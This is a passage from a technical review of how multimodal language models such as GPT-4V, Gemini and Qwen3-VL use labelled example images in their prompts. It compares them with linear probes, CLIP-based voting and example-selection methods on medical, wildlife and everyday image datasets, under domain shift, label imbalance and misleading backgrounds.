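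A third dataset, CRC100K, was harder because GPT-4V had to distinguish eight types of colorectal tissue. Without examples, it labelled all the lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) as tumour and failed on four other types. Five examples per class improved its accuracy on every type, but GPT-4V remained about 18 points behind pathology encoders that could use the whole training set.

Each PatchCamelyon and MHIST test used only 60 images, so the margin of error is wide. The 95% interval for the 88.3% result runs from 80% to 95%. The MHIST test was also easier than usual because it included only images on which all the pathologists had agreed.

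### Whether models use the example images

Many early open models could not use examples. In the tests reported in *MIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), most of them became less accurate as the number of examples grew. *MIBench* notes that most of these models had not been trained on large collections of documents that mix text with several images.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, studied models that did have some ability to learn from examples in the prompt, including the 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS. They took prompts with four examples and changed one part at a time. They removed the images, blanked them, added noise, or moved them to the wrong examples. They also removed or swapped the questions and answers.

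For IDEFICS, altering the images in the examples made little difference on medical tasks or on pictures in unusual styles. On a set of questions about radiology images, wrong answers in the examples reduced accuracy below the zero-shot level, whereas wrong images hardly mattered. On skin lesions, changing either the images or the text had little effect. The images did matter for extracting information from pictures of text, where removing them sometimes made the model perform worse than with no examples.

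Later models have some of the same weaknesses. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and proprietary ones such as Gemini 2.0. Accuracy often fell as they added examples, and the models tended to copy answers from the examples instead of learning the task.

Newer and larger open models make better use of labelled examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures edited to contradict what a model has learned to expect, such as a peacock with three legs. A model that knows peacocks have two legs may answer "2" without counting. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 points on the edited pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the model had learned only the answer format from the examples,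 its accuracy should have risen about equally on both.

The team also ran the blank-image test with the 32-billion-parameter version:

| Task | No examples | 16 examples | 16 examples with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting an animal's legs | 32.1% | 54.4% | 28.4% |
| Naming an animal's colour | 80.3% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| Naming a traffic sign's shape | 86.4% | 94.5% | 81.5% |

Examples with blank images made the model perform slightly worse than no examples did, so the gains depended on the pictures. On pictures of simple shapes, 32 examples with shuffled labels reduced the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL from 81.1% to 57.5%, while that of the 2-billion-parameter version barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large model was evidently learning from the pairing of pictures and labels, which had little effect on the small one.

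Examples can also make small models perform worse. With examples, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 fell from 64.2% to 22.3% on judging which way an object faces. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the long prompts may have contributed to the drop.

These tasks involve counting and describing familiar things, so they don't test whether the same models can learn an unfamiliar class from examples. The brain-scan test by Callaghan and colleagues comes closer to testing this, and in it two examples helped GPT-6 Astra much more than MedGemma. Nobody seems to have published a test of the newest frontier models with hundreds of labelled images.

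### The same labels in a simple classifier

Someone with labelled images could put them in a prompt, train a linear probe on them, or use a contrastive encoder to compare them with the new image. A fair comparison of these methods gives each one the same labelled images.

Ferber and colleagues compared GPT-4V with classifiers trained on the same example images it saw. For each test image, they trained a classification layer on top of each of four ordinary image networks. With ten examples per class, GPT-4V beat the best of these classifiers by 3.3 points on MHIST and 6.6 on PatchCamelyon.

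With 60 test images each, those leads amount to two and four images. The classifiers were also weak baselines, because their networks were first trained on everyday photographs and then for only ten passes over 20 tissue patches. A probe on Phikon, the pathology encoder used to find similar images, would have been a stronger test. Phikon scored 10 points higher than GPT-4V when it could search the whole MHIST training set for similar images, but this gave it far more labels.

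Garosi and colleagues ran a larger comparison on ten datasets, with up to 16 labelled images per class. They tested CLIP in two ways. The first was a vote among the labelled images most similar to the new one. The second, a method called Tip-Adapter, adds the similarity to the labelled images to CLIP's usual similarity to the class name. With $C_c$ for the labelled images of class *c* and ω for a weight, they write its score as

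$$s(c) = \cos\big(f_I(x), f_T(t_c)\big) + \omega \sum_{x_i \in C_c} \cos\big(f_I(x), f_I(x_i)\big)$$

The multimodal language models had access to the same labelled images, but only the 16 most similar to the test image went into the prompt. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with a large CLIP model:

| Dataset | Qwen2-VL, zero-shot | Qwen2-VL, 16 examples | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP with Tip-Adapter | CLIP with a vote |
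|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 33.9% | 53.8% | 60.2% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Textures | 61.9% | 74.8% | 53.7% | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| Aircraft models | 50.3% | 70.0% | 32.7% | 44.3% | 44.2% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 86.8% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 81.6% |
| Average of ten datasets | 61.3% | 79.0% | 72.9% | 79.8% | 76.8% |

Garosi and colleagues conclude that language models given labelled examples can match contrastive encoders. This is true on average, but results vary widely between datasets. Qwen2-VL scored about 26 points higher than the contrastive encoders on aircraft, where it was already ahead without examples, and 24 to 29 points lower on EuroSAT, the only satellite dataset. Qwen2-VL was the strongest of the five language models tested. LLaVA-OneVision averaged only 60.8% with the same number of examples.

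*In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that, on both datasets of wound photographs tested, the best models given similar examples were more accurate than a vote among the labels of similar images. On one dataset, the vote scored 46.7% (95% interval 36.7% to 56.7%). In *DeepTaxon*, by contrast, the untrained language model did worse than copying the label of the most similar photograph.

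A third option is to train a simple classifier on the language model's features. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2-VL on 1,000 small tasks, each with ten classes and four labelled images per class. It compared features from the model's final layer with those from its 784 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the model draws on. About a quarter of the heads gave better features for classification than the final layer, and the best few were more than 10 points more accurate.

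One method uses the labelled images to find the model's most useful attention heads for a task, then averages the predictions of simple classifiers built on those heads, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Its developers report the best results to date on 12 datasets among methods that need no further training. The method needs access to the model's internal features, so it can't be used with GPT or Gemini through their ordinary interfaces.

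### What the examples cost

Each example makes the prompt longer, and the user normally pays for the whole prompt again with every request. Jiang and colleagues calculated that, at 2024 prices for Gemini 1.5 Pro, classifying one TerraIncognita image cost 0.4 cents without examples and $1.84 with 810 examples. Putting 50 test images into each request reduced the cost with examples to about 4 cents per image. On most datasets, this did not reduce accuracy by much and sometimes improved it.

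With open models, the main drawbacks of adding examples are longer running time and higher memory use. Jindal and colleagues measured about 550 tokens per example image, so five examples made a prompt almost six times as long. They tried replacing each example image with a text of about 95 tokens, which the model had written in advance to explain how to recognise the class. With five examples, this cut the average time per image from 0.55 to 0.17 seconds.

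The text versions were also more accurate when prompts had to be short. With prompts of roughly 1,500 tokens, the small model Gemma 3 averaged 56.3% with example images and about 75% when some or all of the examples were text. Replacing a single image with text improved accuracy most on EuroSAT, possibly because the text made it easier for the model to copy the label of the most similar training image. That label is often correct on EuroSAT. Comparing these results with the accuracy of simply copying the label would show whether the descriptions themselves helped.

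A linear probe avoids most of these problems. The encoder processes each labelled image once, and classifying a new image takes the same time whether the probe learned from 20 labels or 20,000. But a probe can choose only among classes for which it has labelled images. A prompt can also name classes without giving examples, which is useful when a rare species or disease has no labelled images.

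## What happens when the examples differ from the test images?

A user's labelled images often come from a different source than the images to classify, such as another hospital or another set of cameras. In tests of models from 2023 and 2024, examples from another source still raised accuracy on several datasets, sometimes almost as much as examples from the same source. But an uneven mix of labels usually lowered accuracy, and one randomly chosen example often made Gemini less accurate than no example at all. Choosing examples that resemble the test image works better, but a vote among the labels of those examples might do as well as the model.

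### Examples from another domain

Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-4V in 2023. For each of four datasets, they picked two classes and two domains. They showed the model one labelled image of each class from the first domain, then asked it to classify images from the second. Accuracy was 3.7 points higher with the examples than without them on Camelyon17, 8.4 on COVID, 2.4 on a set of molecular diagrams and 16.7 on NIH-Chest. They did not try examples from the second domain, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit was lost because the domains differed.

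In one reported case, GPT-4V labelled a healthy chest X-ray "Pneumonia" without examples and "Normal" with them. It gave a confidence of 0.85 both times, so the score didn't help identify the error.

Zhang, Li and colleagues took two domains from each dataset, drew the examples from one and the test images from the other, and compared the results with those for examples from the test images' own distribution. The table, which uses figures from the 2024 version of the study, shows how many points eight examples added to the zero-shot score.

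| Model and dataset | Examples from the same distribution | Examples from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, iWildCam | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4V, HAM10000 | 20.3 | 13.9 |
| Gemini Pro, HAM10000 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

Examples from another domain kept between two-thirds and all of the gain, but the comparison is noisy. On the chest scans of CT-XCOV, two examples from another domain raised Gemini's accuracy by 24.5 points, while two from the same distribution lowered it by one point. Scans from a different hospital are unlikely to be that much more useful than scans from the same one, so chance or a difference in the test images probably explains much of this gap. The 2025 paper also contradicts itself on this test, listing domain shifts among the weaknesses of in-context learning in its abstract but stating in its list of contributions that they do not significantly hinder the models.

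Huang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they took the examples from a different dataset. They tested two older open models, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2, on two sets of questions about pictures, OK-VQA and TextVQA. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more examples from the same dataset as the test question, but often rose little or not at all with more examples from the other dataset. Choosing examples similar to the test question worked better than choosing at random only when the examples came from the same dataset, and worked worse than random when they came from the other.

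Part of the problem was the answer format. The scoring required an exact match, so OpenFlamingo lost credit for a correct answer that used two words instead of one. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the class names and answer format the same and changed only the source of the pictures, which may be why examples from other sources helped more in their tests.

### Uneven numbers of examples per class

Suppose a prompt has seven examples of healthy lungs and one of pneumonia. A model could infer that pneumonia is rare. For two classes *a* and *b*, Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing an image *x*:

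$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

The last fraction is how common the classes are relative to each other. If a model estimated this ratio from the examples, it would choose pneumonia only when the evidence in the image favoured it by more than seven to one. In a test where half the patients have pneumonia, the model would miss cases as a result.

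Zhang, Li and colleagues varied the ratio of labels among eight examples while keeping the test images the same. The 2025 paper calls the models GPT-4 and Gemini, but its scores are identical to those in the 2024 version, so they are also for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro.

| Model and dataset | 1:7 | 2:6 | 4:4 | 6:2 | 7:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, XCOVFour | 90.8% | 82.0% | 91.7% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
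| GPT-4V, NIH-Chest | 71.9% | 70.7% | 75.7% | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4V, CT-XCOV | 44.5% | 47.1% | 54.0% | 50.2% | 48.6% |
| Gemini Pro, XCOVFour | 73.2% | 74.5% | 82.8% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Gemini Pro, NIH-Chest | 64.1% | 67.6% | 68.0% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemini Pro, CT-XCOV | 71.7% | 65.9% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 74.2% |

Giving the models more examples of one class than the other lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 cases. Gemini's accuracy on XCOVFour fell by up to 12.9 points, to below the 74% it scored with no examples. But GPT-4V did best on that dataset when it had more examples of the first class than of the second.

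The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. If the models were simply copying the ratio in the examples, a more extreme ratio should lower their scores more, but Gemini lost 13.1 points on CT-XCOV at 2:6 and only 7.3 at 1:7. GPT-4V's scores on CT-XCOV are especially doubtful because it scored 43.8% with eight balanced examples in the same-distribution test, about the same as its lowest score with uneven ones.

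### Misleading backgrounds

Examples can also contain a pattern that doesn't hold in the test images. Suppose every deer in the prompt comes from a river camera and every lynx from a forest camera. The model might learn to tell the cameras apart instead of the animals. Zhang, Li and colleagues built prompts like this from pairs of classes and domains. They then tested only the opposite combinations, here lynx at the river and deer in the forest, so a model that relied entirely on the background would always be wrong.

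| Dataset | GPT-4V, none | 2 | 4 | 8 | Gemini Pro, none | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 89.6% | 49.0% | 78.4% | 80.3% | 46.9% | 64.1% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| DomainNet | 85.0% | 73.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| iWildCam | 80.0% | 86.0% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 93.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
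| HAM10000 | 49.0% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

The worst result was GPT-4V's fall from 89.6% to 49.0% on the coloured digits with two examples. On DomainNet, its score first fell from 85.0% to 73.0%, then rose to 97.0% with eight examples, even though all eight contained the misleading pattern. No score came near zero, so neither model relied only on the background.

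Accuracy was higher with eight examples than with none in seven of the ten cases, which is weak support for the researchers' warning that such patterns pose a substantial threat. But zero-shot accuracy is the wrong baseline, because examples with a misleading pattern can still be better than no examples. The researchers needed to test a second set of examples without the pattern to measure the harm.

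The gain from ordinary examples on HAM10000 is a rough substitute. Eight ordinary examples raised GPT-4V's accuracy by 20.3 points and Gemini's by 18.2, compared with 2.0 and 5.9 in this experiment. The test images differed, but the gap suggests that the misleading pattern removed much of the benefit. Most of GPT-4V's scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test images per dataset. The margin of error would then be up to 10 points, so the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

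### Three ways to choose an example

Zhou and colleagues asked whether better selection could make examples from other domains more useful. They tested Gemini Pro on 450 images per dataset. The examples always came from domains other than the one being tested, for instance from four hospitals when the test images came from a fifth. They compared three methods:

- Random selection picks any labelled image.
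- Nearest-neighbour selection uses CLIP to find the labelled images whose features have the highest cosine similarity to those of the test image.
- Domain-invariant selection, their own method, does the same search after training the CLIP encoder to ignore differences between domains.

They developed the third method because CLIP may match tissue patches by their staining instead of by disease. The training uses a contrastive loss. Let *z* be the features of an image, $z^{+}$ those of another image of the same class, possibly from another hospital, and $z_k$ those of each image in the comparison, including the matching one. Then

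$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(z \cdot z_k/\tau)}\right]$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar images, and the team set it to 1. Suppose a tumour patch is compared with a tumour patch from another hospital and two normal patches, one of them from its own hospital. If the features reflect the disease, the product $z \cdot z$ might be 2 for the other tumour and 0 for both normal patches, which gives a loss of 0.24. If they reflect the hospital, it might be 2 for the normal patch from the same hospital and 0 for the others, which gives a loss of 2.24. Training therefore pulls the features of tumours from different hospitals together and pushes those of normal tissue away. The team added this loss to the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels, with equal weight.

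The table shows Gemini's accuracy with one example.

| Dataset | No example | Random | Nearest neighbour | Domain-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| COVID | 52.8% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| HAM10000 | 32.6% | 25.7% | 28.7% | 40.9% |
| NIH-Chest | 13.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 13.4% |

Giving the model one random example lowered accuracy on all four datasets, including by 8.2 points on COVID. Nearest-neighbour selection helped only on Camelyon17. The trained selector did best on every dataset, but its gains over using no example were clear only on Camelyon17 (8.6 points) and HAM10000 (8.3 points). The claim that these gains are significant on every dataset is wrong for NIH-Chest, where the gain was 0.1 points, and doubtful for COVID.

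Some domains also had large losses that the averages don't show. With the trained selector, Gemini's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 67.1% in one of COVID's two domains but fell from 62.2% to 39.9% in the other. On one of HAM10000's four sources, it fell from 42.2% to 25.2%. These swings may be partly due to class imbalance, since a single example shows only one class.

The contrastive loss seems to account for only part of the improvement. In a separate run, nearest-neighbour selection averaged 39.1% over the four datasets. Training the encoder with the ordinary label loss raised this to 40.9%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 43.1%. Replacing CLIP with DINO, an encoder trained without text, gave 41.8% with no further training. On COVID, DINO reached 59.7% without further training, 6 points higher than with it.

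Results also depended on the language model. On HAM10000, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus improved with every selection method, including random choice, which had made Gemini worse.

### Why 73 correct images out of 77 means little

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the choice of example matters by asking Gemini about each of 77 Camelyon17 patches from one hospital 50 times, with a different single example each time. Without examples, Gemini was right on 54.55% of the patches, which is 42 of 77 (the paper prints 44). For 73 patches, at least one of the 50 examples led to a correct answer. The team concludes that suitable examples could raise accuracy by up to 40.25 percentage points.

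But the task has only two classes, and 50 tries are a lot. If a model is right with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in *n* tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a coin flip, *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 50, so the chance of never being right is about one in a thousand trillion. Coin flips would almost certainly "solve" all 77 patches, four more than Gemini. A model that was right only 6% of the time would solve about 73 on average. A model that just copied the label of the example would also get all 77, as long as both labels appeared among the 50 examples.

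The reported variance adds no information beyond the mean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues point to a patch on which Gemini had a mean accuracy of 70% and a variance of 21%. When every answer is either right or wrong, the variance is always *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mean accuracy, so a mean of 70% always gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 21%.

Gemini's answers changed between tries, but the experiment can't show that some examples are better than others. The team could have tested this by repeating each prompt several times to see how often the answer changes when the example stays the same. They could also have picked the examples that worked best on half of the patches and tried them on the other half.

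### Would a vote do as well?

In Zhou and colleagues' main results, seven examples chosen by the trained selector raised Gemini's accuracy by 34.2 points on Camelyon17 and 16.9 on HAM10000. But the selector learned from labelled images in the other domains, so it may already have done most of the classification. If six of the seven examples it retrieves are labelled "tumour", Gemini only has to give the most common label.

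The team's figures suggest that this is roughly what happened. They fine-tuned their CLIP classifier in a similar way, and it beat zero-shot Gemini by 32.4 points on Camelyon17, which puts it at about 87%. Gemini with selected examples beat this classifier by only 1.4 points, or about six images out of 450. On HAM10000, Gemini's lead over the classifier was 4.4 points.

With a single example, Gemini probably did worse than the selector could have done alone by copying the label of the nearest example. An encoder that classifies about 87% of images correctly should usually place a test image close to others of its own class, so copying would probably have scored far above Gemini's 62.8%. Zhou and colleagues did not test this or any other vote, so the comparison is an estimate.

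The reported leads over the classifier may also be slightly too high, because the team tried one to seven examples and reported only the best accuracy. If all seven settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look about 1.35 standard errors better than it was. With 450 images, that is about 2 points on Camelyon17 and NIH-Chest, more than the reported leads of 1.4 and 1.6. The real bias is probably smaller, since all the settings used the same images. On Camelyon17, accuracy also kept rising with the number of examples, so the best setting was less likely to have come out ahead by chance.

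Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, tested the voting explanation directly on the open model IDEFICS, with 9 billion parameters. They retrieved the most similar labelled images with CLIP and compared the model's answer with a weighted vote. With $S_i$ for the similarity of example *i* to the test image and $y_i$ for its label, the vote picks

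$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} e^{S_i}$$

The model did no better than the vote. Replacing the retrieved pictures with random ones but keeping the original labels made little difference, while replacing the labels lowered accuracy sharply. IDEFICS evidently relied more on the retrieved labels than on the pictures. It also tended to copy the last example in the prompt, which was the most similar one. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) likewise found, in captioning tests of seven models, that the models paid attention mainly to the text of the examples.

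When the examples were chosen at random, however, the pictures did affect IDEFICS's accuracy. On two classification datasets, removing the pictures or replacing them with random ones brought accuracy back to about the zero-shot level. So the model could learn something from example pictures, but it relied mostly on the labels once the search had supplied good labels.

### Photographs as examples for drawings

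An earlier study by Gu, Beirami and colleagues, *Towards Robust Prompts on Vision-Language Models* (2023), included both a vote and a change of image style. They used MAGMA, a small open model, and five labelled ImageNet photographs for each of eight classes. For each test image, they put the eight most similar photographs in the prompt. The vote also used the eight nearest photographs. They also trained a linear probe on all 40.

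The last method in the table, prompt learning, replaces the examples with a long series of vectors that don't correspond to any words or pictures. Training adjusts these vectors using all 40 photographs but doesn't change the model's weights.

| Test images | No examples | 8 similar examples | Vote | Linear probe | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 80.8% | 90.8% | 79.3% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
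| Newer photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 82.9% | 91.7% | 78.8% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 67.5% | 51.0% | 40.2% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded (ImageNet-C) | 62.4% | 54.9% | 34.0% | 64.5% | 66.6% |
| Sketches | 72.3% | 48.8% | 36.5% | 64.2% | 71.3% |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 62.9% | 58.7% | 40.4% | 61.9% | 65.8% |

Using photographs as examples raised accuracy by about 9 to 10 points when the test images were photographs of the same kind. It lowered accuracy on the four other sets, by more than 23 points on sketches. The search probably found photographs that superficially resembled the sketch but showed the wrong object, since the vote was right on only 36.5% of sketches. The answer format can't explain the drop, because MAGMA scored the probability of each class name and always chose one from the list.

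The language model beat the vote on all six sets, by 11 to 21 points, but this is limited evidence against Bertini Baldassini and colleagues. MAGMA also beat the vote without any examples, because it had already learned the meaning of the class names in training. The vote was also weak by design, since with only five photographs per class, at least three of its eight neighbours had to come from the wrong classes. For tissue slides, where Gemini was close to chance without examples, a language model can add much less from its training. The voting objection is therefore stronger for the medical results of Zhou and colleagues than for everyday objects.

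Learned prompts held up better than example photographs on all the unfamiliar sets, but they lowered accuracy on new classes. When Gu and colleagues tested the model on eight ImageNet classes that the labelled photographs did not cover, accuracy fell from 82.7% without examples to 43.5% with the learned prompt and 66.0% with similar examples. A version that also fed the model the test image at several sizes reached 73.3%, still below the score without examples. The team used one model and one random choice of classes, so the figures could change with different classes. Prompt learning also needs access to a model's internals, so ordinary users of GPT or Gemini can't apply it.

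### Newer work on choosing examples

*From Small to Large* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the 2024 study by Zhou's team. It renames the method ICL-DG and describes the chosen examples as giving the model a suitable Bayesian prior. The main gains are the same as in the 2024 version.

In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, Lee, Lin and Diao (2026) address another weakness of nearest-neighbour selection. The images most similar to the test image often resemble one another, so they add little new information. Lee, Lin and Diao used reinforcement learning to train a selector that picks a whole set of examples, rewarding it for how well the language model then performed. The selector clearly beat nearest neighbours on tasks with a factual numerical answer by choosing a more varied set, but nearest neighbours remained best for predicting people's subjective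 preferences. The tests involved estimating quantities rather than naming classes, so nobody yet knows whether the method would help with a new hospital or camera.

Even well-balanced examples can lower accuracy on some images. In the leg-counting test by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the prompts mixed ordinary animals with animals edited to have the wrong number of legs. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL by 29.4 points on edited animals but lowered it by 6.3 points on ordinary ones. The model apparently relied less on what it had learned about animals, which led to errors when that knowledge was correct. Such a prompt could therefore lower overall accuracy when nearly all the test images are ordinary.

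Choosing examples well also can't make up for an ability the model lacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task in which prior knowledge doesn't mislead them. Examples did not reliably help, and for some numbers, such as 10 and 15, accuracy fell below the zero-shot score. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that neither selected examples nor fine-tuning helped much on NIH-Chest. If fine-tuning on labelled images from other domains doesn't help, including a few of those images in a prompt is unlikely to help either.
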